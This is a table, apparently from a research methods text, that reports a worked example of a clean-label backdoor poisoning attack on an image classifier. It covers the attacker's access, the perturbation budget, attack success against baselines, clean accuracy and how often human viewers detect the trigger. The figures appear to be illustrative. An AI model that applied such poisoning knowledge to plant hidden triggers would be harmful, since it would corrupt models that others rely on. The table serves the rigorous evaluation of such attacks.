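| Measure of change | The distance or other measure for everything the attacker altered | At most 8 steps per colour value in training and test images; 250 of 50,000 training images altered, with no labels changed |
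| Access | What the attacker knew, could change and could query | Could alter the 250 training images; knew the type of model but could not query it |
| Adversarial inconsistency | Successes among eligible samples, with both baselines | 95 of 900; benign model with the trigger, 18; backdoored model without it, 9 |
| Benign consistency | Accuracy before and after, changes in both directions, and the worst class | 940 correct before and 935 after; 15 newly wrong and 10 newly right; the worst class lost 5 of 100 |
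| Stealthiness | Who or what looked, with which reference, and the false alarm rate | Most of five viewers, without the originals, flagged 270 of 900 images with the trigger and 45 of the same 900 without it |
| All three on the same samples | Images that the model labels correctly without the trigger, that receive the target label with it, and that viewers don't flag | 60 of 900, or 6.7% |
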